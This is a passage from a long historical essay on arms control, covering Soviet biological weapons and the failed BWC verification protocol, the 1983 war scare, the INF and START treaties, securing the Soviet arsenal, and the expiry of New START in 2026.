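From about 1965 the FBI and the US Army used double agents to mislead Soviet intelligence about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement in November 1969, they added the false claim that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive biological program. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of that year, a few months before the Central Committee approved the Soviet expansion. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asked whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever". Dmitri Polyakov was a Soviet military intelligence officer who worked for the Americans and passed on some of the false reports.

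The timing makes it plausible that the deception helped the program's supporters. Soviet officials told their scientists that the Americans were still making germ weapons. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured a former American weapons laboratory and complained that the visit was superficial.

Leitenberg calls the operation "incomprehensibly foolish" but concludes that it did not affect the Soviet decision. None of the Central Committee papers he obtained mentions it, none of the officials and scientists he interviewed thought it had mattered, and Soviet intelligence never found a place where the supposed American work was happening. But the papers date from at least fifteen years after the decision, and the scientists lacked the clearance to know how the leadership had made it. The book he wrote with Zilinskas is more cautious and, by FAS's account, allows that the disinformation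 may have reinforced a belief the Soviets already held.

The deception probably did not cause the expansion. The program was four decades old, and Ovchinnikov and Smirnov had their own reasons to enlarge it. But Smirnov had to win over skeptical officers, and a false report from a trusted agent might have helped him. Only the records from 1971, which are closed, could show whether it did.

### Why the United States did not rearm

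The American government suspected Soviet cheating from the late 1970s and had strong evidence of it by 1990, but it never resumed its own biological weapons program. The main reason was probably that the 1969 argument for ending the program had never depended on Soviet restraint. A Soviet germ attack would have increased the value of vaccines and detectors to the United States, but not the value of an anthrax stockpile.

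If the United States had rearmed, it would also have broken the Convention and justified what Soviet officials were already telling their own scientists. By the time Pasechnik provided real proof, the Soviet Union was in crisis, and the United States had a better chance of ending the program by pressure than by competing with it.

### The protocol that failed in 2001

After the Cold War, the treaty's members tried to add the inspections its negotiators had left out. Experts studied possible verification methods from 1991 to 1994, and negotiations on a protocol began in 1995. The 2001 draft would have required governments to declare their defensive programs and their most relevant laboratories and factories. An international organization would have sent inspectors on routine visits to some of these sites, and could have investigated suspected violations at short notice.

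The United States rejected the draft in July 2001 and opposed further negotiation on it. American officials argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheat but would expose company secrets and American defenses against germ attack. Supporters replied that even imperfect visits would make cheating riskier and more expensive. Since the talks worked by consensus, the American refusal ended them.

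The American objection was self-interested but had some basis. Inspectors could easily miss a seed stock of bacteria, which fits in a vial the size of a thumbnail. A government can also keep a plant in reserve until a war approaches, as the Soviet Union did. Inspectors would also have to judge whether work on dangerous agents was defensive, and some American work was open to doubt. In September 2001, journalists revealed that American defense agencies had secretly built a small germ production plant from commercial equipment to see whether terrorists could do the same. Washington considered the project defensive but would probably have been suspicious of a similar Russian project.

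Innocent sites also far outnumber guilty ones, which makes false alarms a serious problem. Suppose that illegal work is under way at 5 of 1,000 declared sites, and that an inspection raises suspicion at 80% of guilty sites and 5% of innocent ones. Inspectors would suspect 4 guilty sites and about 50 innocent ones. Fewer than one suspicion in thirteen would be correct, and each would be an accusation against a government. Inspectors would need further visits to tell the guilty sites from the innocent ones, and those visits would expose more of the sites' legitimate secrets. Inspections of declared sites would also miss any laboratory that a government had not declared.

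Inspection can still be useful. The Western visits of the early 1990s confirmed much of what the defectors had said, because the experts knew where to go and what to ask. The draft protocol would have been weakest at finding a secret program without that knowledge.

### The American AI proposal

For more than two decades after 2001, the United States showed little interest in verification. Then, on 23 September 2025, President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". An article for the Carnegie Endowment called the statement a "meaningful opportunity" to strengthen the treaty.

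The government published no plan. According to UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), it held a lunchtime event for diplomats in Geneva on 15 December, and the program included the question "What exactly is AI?" Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested using AI to help governments fill in the treaty's voluntary reports, flag worrying research, watch supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a critical account of the event, points out that DiNanno raised verification only in his last paragraph and did not connect it with AI.

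The uses DiNanno listed could help inspectors decide where to look. Software that searches trade records and scientific papers might find a pattern that people would miss. But it would have the same problem with false alarms, and a government that wanted to hide a program would keep it out of those records. Inspectors would still have to visit the suspicious sites, and the United States has not said whether it would now accept such visits.

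### The treaty in 2026

In 2022 the Convention's members set up a working group to strengthen it, with compliance and verification among its seven topics. In December 2025 the group failed to agree on its final report (Guthrie, 2025). Russia then blocked the agenda of the members' annual meeting, which broke up after one day.

The draft report would create another working group, open to all members, to develop ways of checking compliance. At the August 2026 session the United States questioned wording about whether such measures could be legally binding. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the text by the session's end. They were further from success than that figure suggests, because the remaining passages included some of the oldest disputes, such as how far countries may restrict exports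 of biological equipment, and nothing is final until every member accepts the whole report. Italy's ambassador, who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

The group's last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, urged delegates to reach consensus and noted that the treaty still has no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). If they agree, a conference in 2027 can adopt their recommendations. Adopting those on verification would start a new round of talks, and any inspections would need a further agreement.

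### What the ban achieved

CBW Events credits the Convention with a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many people feared, which it calls an "underlying success." The Convention has 189 members, and no government openly claims a right to these weapons. Even the Soviet Union gave up the deterrent value of its weapons to appear to comply, since, as Zilinskas notes, a secret weapon cannot deter anyone. Besides the Soviet program, the best-documented programs since 1975 are those of South Africa, which was a member, and Iraq, which had signed but not ratified.

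The ban is only part of the reason governments have done without germ weapons. Many also shared the American view that the weapons had little military use. Some programs may also remain undiscovered. A list of known programs made in 1988 would have omitted most of the Soviet program, the largest in history. Outsiders learned its extent from people who left it, and it shrank because the Soviet Union was collapsing and Western governments applied pressure, with almost no help from the treaty's own procedures.

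The Convention probably lowered the chance of biological war for most countries, by making a weapons program shameful and giving governments that did not want one a reason to expect that their neighbors did not want one either. It gave them much less protection against a powerful state willing to lie. American reports still question Russia's compliance, and The Washington Times (2025) describes similar concerns about Chinese research on toxins. Leitenberg and Zilinskas thought Russia might have kept part of its offensive program, but they allowed that the situation in the three closed laboratories might be better than people feared.

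## 1979 to 1991: the war scare of 1983 and the end of the Cold War

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began replacing its old missiles aimed at Western Europe with the SS-20, which moved by road and carried three warheads. The SALT agreements did not cover it because it could not reach most of the United States. In December 1979, the month Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, NATO decided to station 572 new American missiles in Western Europe from late 1983 unless negotiations made them unnecessary. Most were slow, low-flying cruise missiles, but 108 were Pershing IIs, fast ballistic missiles accurate enough to threaten command bunkers.

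Soviet leaders were most worried about the Pershing II's short flight time. Yuri Andropov, who succeeded Brezhnev in November 1982, told a West German politician two months later that it could reach Soviet territory in about six minutes, compared with thirty for a missile fired from America. The National Security Archive (2018) published his remarks in a collection of Soviet documents.

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced a research program, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), to defend the United States against ballistic missiles. Soviet planners feared that accurate new American missiles would destroy most of their forces in a first strike and that SDI would then stop the few missiles they had left. McNamara had made much the same argument against missile defenses to Kosygin in 1967, when the Soviets were the ones arguing for them.

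### The Korean airliner and Petrov's alarm

American forces were also probing Soviet defenses. Ships sailed close to Soviet waters and launched aircraft that flew towards Soviet airspace and turned back just before entering it. In the spring of 1983, during a large Pacific exercise, navy aircraft made a mock bombing run over a Soviet-held island north of Japan. According to the National Security Archive, Andropov responded by ordering his forces to shoot down any aircraft that crossed the border again.

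On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course on its way to Seoul, killing all 269 people on board. Soviet officials said they had thought it was a spy plane. Reagan called the attack an act of barbarism.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September, the Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, doubted the report because he expected a real first strike to involve many more missiles and because the system could not confirm that it had seen their exhaust trails. He told his superiors that the alarm was false. According to Lewis and colleagues, it took another 15 to 20 minutes to confirm that he was right. Petrov later suggested that the satellite had seen reflected sunlight.

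Petrov made a good decision under great pressure, but a different one would probably not have started a war, although *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022) suggests that he may have saved the world. The computer sent missile alarms up the chain of command automatically, and officers at several higher levels would have assessed this one before the leadership acted. The Soviet Union had also organized its forces mainly to retaliate after absorbing an attack, so its leaders would probably have waited for explosions on Soviet soil. This is not certain, because a CIA report obtained by the National Security Archive credits the Soviets with a doctrine of launching on warning.

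### Did Soviet leaders expect an attack in November?

Able Archer 83 was a NATO exercise in which headquarters staff practiced the procedures for using nuclear weapons. NATO held an Able Archer exercise every year, but the 1983 version used new message formats and simulated a move through every stage of alert. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. The nuclear part ran from 7 to 11 November.

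The claim that the exercise nearly caused a war first came from Oleg Gordievsky, an officer of the KGB, the Soviet security service, who was spying for Britain. He said that KGB headquarters had warned its stations of a possible countdown to a first strike. The KGB had been watching for signs of a first strike since 1981, under a project called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". The signs included full parking lots at government offices, changes at blood banks and the mass slaughter of livestock.

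An American presidential advisory board investigated the episode in 1989 and concluded in February 1990 that the United States might have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger" without meaning to. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) summarizes the board's evidence. Soviet helicopters moved nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. From 4 to 10 November 1983, the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's military alliance, also grounded all its aircraft except those on intelligence flights, probably to keep as many as possible ready for combat.

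Miles argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, an article based largely on East European archives, that Soviet leaders never thought an attack was coming. The Politburo, the party's ruling committee, held an emergency meeting after the destruction of the airliner, but its meetings on 15 and 24 November dealt mainly with domestic affairs. Several senior officials later denied that there had been a war scare. East German officers knew the exercise's script in advance. RYaN was still a research project, and its designers did not finalize its list of 292 warning signs until 1986. Miles also notes that the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise reached the simulated use of nuclear weapons, but the aircraft stayed grounded until the 10th, which weakens this point.

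Both sides of the debate cite General Viktor Yesin of the Soviet missile forces. He told interviewers that his commanders knew NATO was holding an exercise, but also that his forces had gone on combat alert and that the chief of the General Staff was following events constantly. These statements are largely compatible, since officers can believe that an exercise is probably genuine and still prepare in case it is not.

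Miles is probably right about the leaders. Even the National Security Archive, which considers the war scare real, has found no evidence that a Soviet launch was imminent. But some Soviet units did prepare for nuclear war. Leonard Perroots, the US Air Force's intelligence chief in Europe, later reported that a Soviet air army's alert had included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". During the exercise, he had seen signs of unusual Soviet activity but advised against raising the American alert level.

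That decision kept each side's alarm from feeding the other's, the process that had worried Schelling in 1958. Perroots had no guidance about Soviet fears, and the advisory board called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". The CIA conceded in 1989 that another officer in his position might have recommended an alert, with serious consequences.

### Reagan changes his tone

On 18 November Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone should tell them nobody intended to attack. In January 1984 he gave a speech about the two countries' common interest in avoiding war. That June, after reading a CIA memorandum on Soviet military activity, he called the events "really scary".

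Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, points out that Reagan's belief in a war scare could have changed his policy even if the belief was mistaken. But Robert McFarlane, his national security adviser, recalled that Reagan had thought the Soviets were either strangely paranoid or pretending to be afraid. Reagan also had other reasons to soften his tone. He disliked relying on nuclear deterrence, and a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas had left him "greatly depressed" in October 1983. By 1984 he also thought his military buildup let him negotiate from strength, and he was running for reelection.

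At first Reagan had nobody to negotiate with. The Soviet Union had walked out of the talks on missiles in Europe when the first Pershing IIs arrived in November 1983. Andropov died in February 1984 and his successor, Konstantin Chernenko, in March 1985. Mikhail Gorbachev, who was 54, then took over. He and Reagan met in Geneva that November and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. Many American officials dismissed this as propaganda, but Reagan liked the idea.

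### Reykjavik, October 1986

Gorbachev then suggested a quick meeting, which took place in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October. The Americans expected to prepare for a later summit, but according to Blanton and Savranskaya's *Reykjavik*, Gorbachev came to make a deal because he feared a new arms race. "We will lose this race," he had told his aides, "for we are presently at the limit of our capabilities."

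Gorbachev offered to halve strategic weapons, including the heavy missiles that most worried American planners. He also offered to remove intermediate-range missiles from Europe, and dropped Moscow's earlier demand to count British and French forces. By the last session, the two leaders were talking about eliminating all their nuclear weapons by 1996.

Gorbachev's condition was that both countries keep the ABM Treaty for ten years and confine SDI testing to laboratories. Reagan refused. He thought of SDI as a gas mask that people keep after banning poison gas, in case somebody cheats, and he offered to share it. Gorbachev replied that the Americans would not even share milking machines. He feared that SDI would lead to weapons in space and a first strike. His scientists had told him that it would probably not work and would be cheap to counter, but he also worried about his generals, who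 already thought he had conceded too much.

Less than three weeks later, the Politburo accepted some SDI testing outside laboratories, though not in space. By then the Americans were retreating from the offers made in Reykjavik. According to *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006), the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that eliminating ballistic missiles would require large increases in other military spending. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, was horrified that Reagan had been ready to abandon nuclear deterrence.

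So agreement on the word "laboratory" would probably not have led to abolition. The negotiators had no plan for finding hidden warheads, and in a world without nuclear weapons a few hidden ones would have been decisive, as they would have been in 1946. During the all-night staff talks, the Soviet adviser Georgi Arbatov said the American proposals required "an exceptional level of trust". But the meeting showed each leader that the other was serious, and it settled much of the content of the next two treaties.

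### How the INF Treaty worked

In February 1987 Gorbachev agreed to negotiate on intermediate-range missiles without waiting for a settlement on SDI. He and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on 8 December. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, including those with conventional warheads.

Under the treaty, the two countries had three years to destroy the missiles it covered, and they finished in May 1991. They burned, crushed, cut up or blew up 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. Each side could remove and keep the warheads. The treaty affected only about 4% of the two countries' warheads, but these included the ones that could arrive with the least warning.

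Each country first declared where its missiles were and how many it had. Inspectors visited to check the count, watched the missiles being destroyed, and returned to confirm that the bases had closed. For 13 years they could also visit declared sites at short notice. Each side stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. The inspectors at the Soviet factory, in Votkinsk, checked large containers leaving the plant because it still made a permitted long-range missile that resembled the SS-20.

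A complete ban made verification easier, because any banned missile found after the deadline was a violation. If the INF Treaty had allowed each side 100 missiles, an inspector who found one would have had to establish whether that side had more than 100. The American consultants of 1946 had used similar reasoning when they proposed to make every national uranium mine illegal.

### Why the Soviets accepted inspectors

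The trade-off between transparency and security had become less severe since 1946. By the 1980s the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads on submarines and in silos, and was adding missiles that moved by road and rail. Satellites had already photographed its fixed bases, so inspectors could learn little that would help the United States disarm it by force.

This explains why inspection was safer, but not why the Soviet Union took so long to accept it. The Soviet Union had a secure retaliatory force by the early 1970s and still refused inspectors. One reason is that SALT I limited silos and submarines, which satellites could count, while the INF Treaty covered small mobile missiles and spares in storage.

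The other reason was Gorbachev. Earlier Soviet leaders had used secrecy to protect the political system as well as the armed forces. Gorbachev thought it was damaging the country, especially after officials tried to conceal the nuclear accident at Chernobyl in April 1986. That July he let American scientists install earthquake detectors near the main Soviet nuclear test site. In September his government signed an agreement with 34 other countries that allowed inspections of military exercises on Soviet territory. Neither step did the Soviet Union any obvious harm.

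The United States had demanded inspections for forty years, but now its military and intelligence agencies did not want Soviet inspectors visiting any site they chose, and Washington reduced its demands. Blanton and Savranskaya report that American military objections to on-site inspection delayed START, the next treaty, for years.

### START I and the cuts of autumn 1991

Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) in Moscow on 31 July 1991. SALT had capped forces that were still growing, but START required large cuts. Over seven years, each side would reduce its strategic weapons to these limits:

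| | Limit for each side |
|---|---|
| Missiles and heavy bombers | 1,600 |
| Warheads, as the treaty counted them | 6,000 |
| Warheads on ballistic missiles | 4,900 |
| Warheads on heavy land-based missiles | 1,540 |

The limit on heavy missiles would halve the Soviet force of 308, each carrying ten warheads. Inspectors could also look under the nose cones of selected missiles to check that they carried no more warheads than declared. This partly filled the gap that MIRVs had opened in SALT I.

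The 6,000 figure was lower than the real number of weapons because a bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead, even if it could carry sixteen bombs. Negotiators counted bombers leniently because the planes are too slow for a surprise attack.

Less than three weeks after the signing, Soviet hard-liners detained Gorbachev and tried to seize power. The coup failed, but it raised doubts about who would control the Soviet arsenal, particularly the thousands of short-range weapons spread across the country. A treaty on these weapons would have taken years and been hard to verify. On 27 September Bush announced that the United States would act alone and invited the Soviets to respond.

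He ordered the withdrawal and destruction of all American nuclear artillery shells and warheads for short-range ground-launched missiles, and removed short-range nuclear weapons from ships. He also took bombers off alert, along with 450 missiles that START would eliminate. On 5 October Gorbachev announced similar steps, including taking 503 missiles off alert. This was the kind of arms control without a treaty that Schelling and Halperin had described in 1961.

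The method was fast, but neither side could inspect the other's cuts, and either could reverse them without breaking a treaty. Bush took little military risk, because the short-range weapons in West Germany were meant to stop an invasion through East Germany, which no longer existed.

### Why the Cold War ended

The Soviet economy gave Gorbachev a strong reason to seek agreements. Growth had slowed, the armed forces took a very large share of output, and the price of oil, the main export, collapsed in 1986. Even Yegor Ligachev, who later became one of Gorbachev's conservative critics, told the Politburo that neither country could carry the burden of the arms race any longer. But Andropov and Chernenko had faced most of the same problems without changing foreign policy much. Economic strain made a change in policy more likely but did not determine what the change would be.

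American pressure had mixed effects. The Pershing IIs gave Reagan something to trade, and Gorbachev badly wanted to remove what he called "a gun pressed to our temple". The threat of a costly new arms race also strengthened his case for compromise. But from 1981 to 1984 pressure had produced more Soviet missiles, a Soviet walkout from arms talks and the alerts of November 1983. The dispute over SDI then prevented an agreement at Reykjavik. Pressure seems to have helped only when Moscow had a leader who wanted a settlement and Washington was willing to offer one.

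Gorbachev's ideas are the best explanation for the timing. He argued that neither superpower could be secure if the other felt threatened, and he made some sacrifices to act on it. In December 1988 he told the United Nations that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops and that every country should be free to choose its own system.

Some of these ideas reached Gorbachev through scientists. Soviet and Western researchers had discussed arms control at private conferences since the 1950s, and some of the Soviet participants became his advisers. They told him that he could counter SDI without building a similar system. In February 1987 the physicist Andrei Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had recently released from internal exile, argued publicly for separating missile cuts from the dispute over SDI. Gorbachev separated them two weeks later, though others had also advised him to. These contacts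 began decades before he took power, so their influence depended on having a leader who would listen.

The effect of Western protest movements is harder to assess. E-International Relations credits European peace movements and the new Soviet leadership with defusing the crisis over the missiles. But the missiles still arrived after millions of people marched in 1983. The protests probably did more to push Western governments into negotiating than to change Soviet policy.

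Popular revolt in Eastern Europe finished what Gorbachev had begun. In 1989 Polish voters rejected the communists, Hungary opened its border with Austria, and crowds in East Germany helped bring down the Berlin Wall. Gorbachev had hoped to reform communism in these countries, not end it. But he refused to send troops to save it, unlike his predecessors, who had sent them into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968.

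### Smaller arsenals or the end of the quarrel?

Most of the cuts came after the political change.

| Date | Political event | Nuclear forces |
|---|---|---|
| March 1985 | Gorbachev takes power | World stock close to its peak |
| December 1987 | Reagan and Gorbachev meet in Washington | INF Treaty, covering about 4% of the two countries' warheads |
| February 1989 | Last Soviet troops leave Afghanistan | INF missiles being destroyed |
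| November 1989 | Berlin Wall opens | No agreed cuts in strategic weapons |
| October 1990 | Germany reunites | No agreed cuts in strategic weapons |
| July 1991 | Warsaw Pact dissolves | START I signed |
| September–October 1991 | Soviet Union breaking up after the coup | Unilateral cuts in short-range weapons |

The clearest test came in November 1989, when East Germany's communist government was losing control of the country. The Soviet Union had more than 300,000 troops there, and the two superpowers together still had over 50,000 nuclear warheads. For forty years, planners had feared that an upheaval like this would start a war. But neither side put its nuclear forces on alert, because neither expected the other to attack.

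The end of the political conflict therefore lowered the danger more than the smaller arsenals did. The INF Treaty is a partial exception because it came before the revolutions of 1989. More than a year of cooperation between inspectors and their hosts may have helped calm both governments before the Berlin Wall opened.

Some of the cuts also reduced dangers that good relations could not remove. With the Pershing IIs and SS-20s gone, leaders had more time to check a warning. Withdrawing short-range weapons made it less likely that a field officer would use one or a thief would steal one. These protections mattered more as the Soviet state fell apart. On 25 December 1991, before START I had taken effect, Gorbachev resigned and handed control of the nuclear arsenal to Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president.

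## 1991 to 2026: securing the Soviet arsenal and the lapse of the treaties

The Soviet Union had about 30,000 nuclear warheads when it broke up in December 1991. The main fear shifted from Moscow using its weapons to Moscow losing control of them. Strategic weapons were now spread across four new countries, Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. Guards and weapons scientists were going unpaid, and staff at some plants did not know exactly how much plutonium and enriched uranium they had. Thieves stole some of this material, and in December 1994 police in Prague seized 2.7 kg of highly enriched uranium, about a tenth of what a bomb might require.

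### American money for Soviet weapons

In late 1991 Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican, persuaded Congress to let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million to secure and destroy Soviet weapons. A larger plan had failed weeks earlier because many members did not want to send money to a former enemy during a recession.

American contractors helped cut up submarines and bombers and blow up silos. The program also paid for secure rail cars, fences and a large storage site for fissile material. A related international center gave former weapons scientists civilian work. By 2013 the program had helped destroy more than 900 intercontinental missiles, about 500 silos, 155 bombers and 33 missile submarines.

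The program also counted about 7,600 warheads as "deactivated", meaning they had been removed from their missiles and bombers. Russian workers dismantled warheads in closed plants, without American observers. START I would have required many of the cuts anyway, but Russia could hardly afford to make them, so the program's money probably made them faster and safer. Russia let the main agreement expire in 2013, when it no longer needed the money as badly, and ended most of the remaining work on securing its nuclear material after it seized Crimea in 2014.

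### Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan

Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic warheads on its territory, more than Britain, France and China combined. Kazakhstan had about 1,400 and Belarus about 80. The short-range weapons, which were easier to steal, had all gone to Russia by May 1992. That month the three countries promised to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that Ukraine was the last to agree to return its weapons, in 1994.

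Ukraine hesitated to give up the weapons because it feared Russia. Its soldiers guarded the warheads, but Moscow held the launch codes. Ukrainian engineers might have found a way around the codes, but the country had no plant for maintaining warheads and little money to build one. In exchange for the weapons, Ukraine received reactor fuel, American aid and promises from Russia, the United States and Britain to respect its borders and not to attack it. The three countries signed these promises in Budapest on 5 December 1994, the same day START I took effect. American negotiators insisted on calling them "assurances" rather than "guarantees" because they did not want a duty to defend Ukraine.

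The last warheads left Kazakhstan in 1995, and Ukraine and Belarus in 1996. In 2014 Russia broke its promise to respect Ukraine's borders, and it did so again in 2022, when it invaded the rest of the country. The political scientist John Mearsheimer had argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep nuclear weapons to deter a Russian attack. He was right about the threat, but trying to take control of the weapons could have started a crisis with Russia before Ukraine had a working nuclear force, and would have lost it Western support. Having three fewer nuclear states probably made the 1990s safer, but other governments now have a good reason to distrust similar promises.

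### Turning warheads into reactor fuel

In 1993 the United States agreed to buy 500 tonnes of Russian weapons uranium over twenty years as fuel for power stations. Thomas Neff, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had suggested this in a newspaper article in October 1991.

Russian plants first diluted the uranium. One tonne at 90% uranium-235, mixed with 29.5 tonnes at 1.5%, makes 30.5 tonnes at 4.4%, which suits an ordinary reactor:

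(0.90 + 29.5 × 0.015) ÷ 30.5 ≈ 0.044

The 500 tonnes became more than 14,000 tonnes of fuel, and the last shipment reached the United States in December 2013. Officials counted the 500 tonnes as 20,000 warheads, at 25 kg each. The fuel supplied roughly a tenth of American electricity for much of the period.

Diluted uranium can be enriched again. Most of the work of enrichment goes into the early stages, so uranium at 4.4% has already had about two thirds of the work needed to reach weapons grade. The Russian uranium became unrecoverable because it was shipped abroad and used as reactor fuel. Russia kept several hundred tonnes of weapons uranium, so the sale did not limit the arsenal it could build. But the sale left much less weapons uranium to steal, and it gave Russia's struggling nuclear industry an income.

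### How many warheads are left

*Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025; since updated) puts the world's peak at about 70,300 warheads in 1986. Estimates vary because the Soviet figure was secret, and some are as low as 60,000. In the table, the total includes retired warheads waiting for dismantlement, the stockpile includes only warheads that armed forces could use, and deployed warheads are those on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The 2013 figures come from *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (Kristensen and Norris, 2013), and the 2018 figures come from *World nuclear forces* (2018) by SIPRI, a Swedish research institute.

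| Year | Total | Military stockpiles | Deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | about 70,300 | no separate figure | no separate figure |
| 2013 | over 17,000 | over 10,000 | about 4,400 |
| 2018 | 14,465 | no separate figure | 3,750 |
| 2026 | 12,187 | 9,745 | about 4,012 |

The total number of nuclear warheads has fallen by 83%, mostly in the 1990s. It is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they had already retired. The number of usable warheads rose in 2025 for the ninth year in a row, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026).

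The number of warheads ready to launch within minutes matters more for the chance of a war by mistake, and it has not fallen. Kristensen and Norris estimated about 1,800 in 2013. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates 2,100 to 2,200, although some of the difference may come from better information.

### The ABM and INF treaties

In June 2002, President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the ABM Treaty, which limited missile defenses. He argued that Russia was no longer an enemy and that the treaty prevented the United States from defending itself against terrorists and hostile states such as North Korea. Vladimir Putin called this a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia. The next day, however, Russia abandoned START II, a 1993 treaty that had never taken effect. It would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads, the weapons that gave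 each side the most to gain from striking first.

By the end of 2017 the United States had only 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, far too few to stop a Russian attack, but Russian planners had to consider what the United States might build later. In 2018 Putin presented several new weapons meant to get past American defenses. Kristensen and Korda report that Russia tested one of them, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, in October 2025 over a claimed 14,000 km. That January, President Donald Trump had ordered a much larger defense, including interceptors in space.

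The INF Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles of intermediate range, ended in August 2019. The United States had complained since 2014 that Russia had tested a banned cruise missile. Russia replied that the missile's range was just under the 500 km limit, and that American launchers in Romania, built for defensive interceptors, could also fire banned missiles. Inspectors might have helped settle both complaints, but their right to visit had ended in 2001. American officials also disliked that the treaty did not bind China, which had many such missiles.

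Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a missile that the treaty would have banned. Russia has since used a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, against Ukraine with conventional warheads.

### The end of New START

New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The warhead limit was 74% below START I's, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The two governments also exchanged data and inspected each other's bases.

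Inspections under New START ended before the treaty did, pausing in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resuming. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty but said Russia would keep to the numerical limits. He demanded that the United States stop supporting Ukraine and that Britain and France join arms control talks. *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026) also blames American missile defenses. The United States found that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during 2024.

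In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year, though without verification, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* points out. Trump said it sounded like a good idea but never formally replied. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and Trump called it a "badly negotiated deal" (Breaking Defense, 2026). His officials wanted a treaty that included China and also covered Russia's short-range weapons, which New START had not limited. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that Russia's foreign minister promised his country would stay within the old limits "only as long as" the United States did.

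Extending the limits had no downside, so wanting a broader treaty, though reasonable, was a poor reason to refuse. A year's delay would have kept some restraint on Russia during negotiations, and the United States could still have added warheads later.

### Late 2026

For the first time since 1972, no agreement limits American and Russian strategic weapons, and none is under negotiation. Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported within days of the expiry that the US Navy had begun loading more missiles onto some submarines. The official data that would once have confirmed or refuted this single report no longer exist, which also makes Russia's promise hard to check.

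China has never accepted limits on its arsenal. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it grew from about 600 warheads to 620 during 2025, and the Pentagon expects 1,000 by 2030. China has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia, and the Pentagon believes it has loaded more than 100 missiles into new silos. Most of its warheads are still in storage. Kristensen and Korda think the new deployments, together with an early-warning system under development, are meant to make China's retaliatory force more secure. That could reduce the temptation to strike first, but Washington also sees China as a second large opponent.

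Equal ceilings, the basis of every Soviet-American treaty since SALT II, are harder to set for three countries. Suppose countries A and B each want at least as many weapons as their two rivals combined. Then A ≥ B + C and B ≥ A + C, and adding these gives 0 ≥ 2C, so C can have none. The problem disappears if each country wants only enough of its own weapons to survive an attack, but governments have rarely been content with that.

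The United States accuses China of a secret nuclear test in June 2020 with a yield equal to ten tons of TNT, about 1/1,500 that of the Hiroshima bomb. China denies it. The 1996 treaty banning all tests has never taken effect, and very small underground explosions are as hard to identify from abroad as they were in 1963. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports that the United States has held quiet talks with China about testing, but that diplomats found an American presentation at the United Nations in October "confrontational".

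On 19 November Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen. They repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's statement that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a "dialogue on reducing nuclear risks", but set no timetable. China had long refused arms control until the United States and Russia made deep cuts, and the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi did not repeat this condition. He may have become more open to negotiating, or he may just have been polite as the host. Trump said China had asked whether he would cut 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing".

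The Non-Proliferation Treaty is still in force, but its review conference failed in May 2026 for the third time in a row. The United States and Israel had attacked Iranian nuclear facilities that were under international safeguards. As Flatoff and Kimball (2026) explain in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, American diplomats insisted on a sentence stating that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and wanted the conference to condemn the attacks. The five recognized nuclear powers, who agreed on little else, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The next conference is in 2031.

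### What can be undone, and how fast

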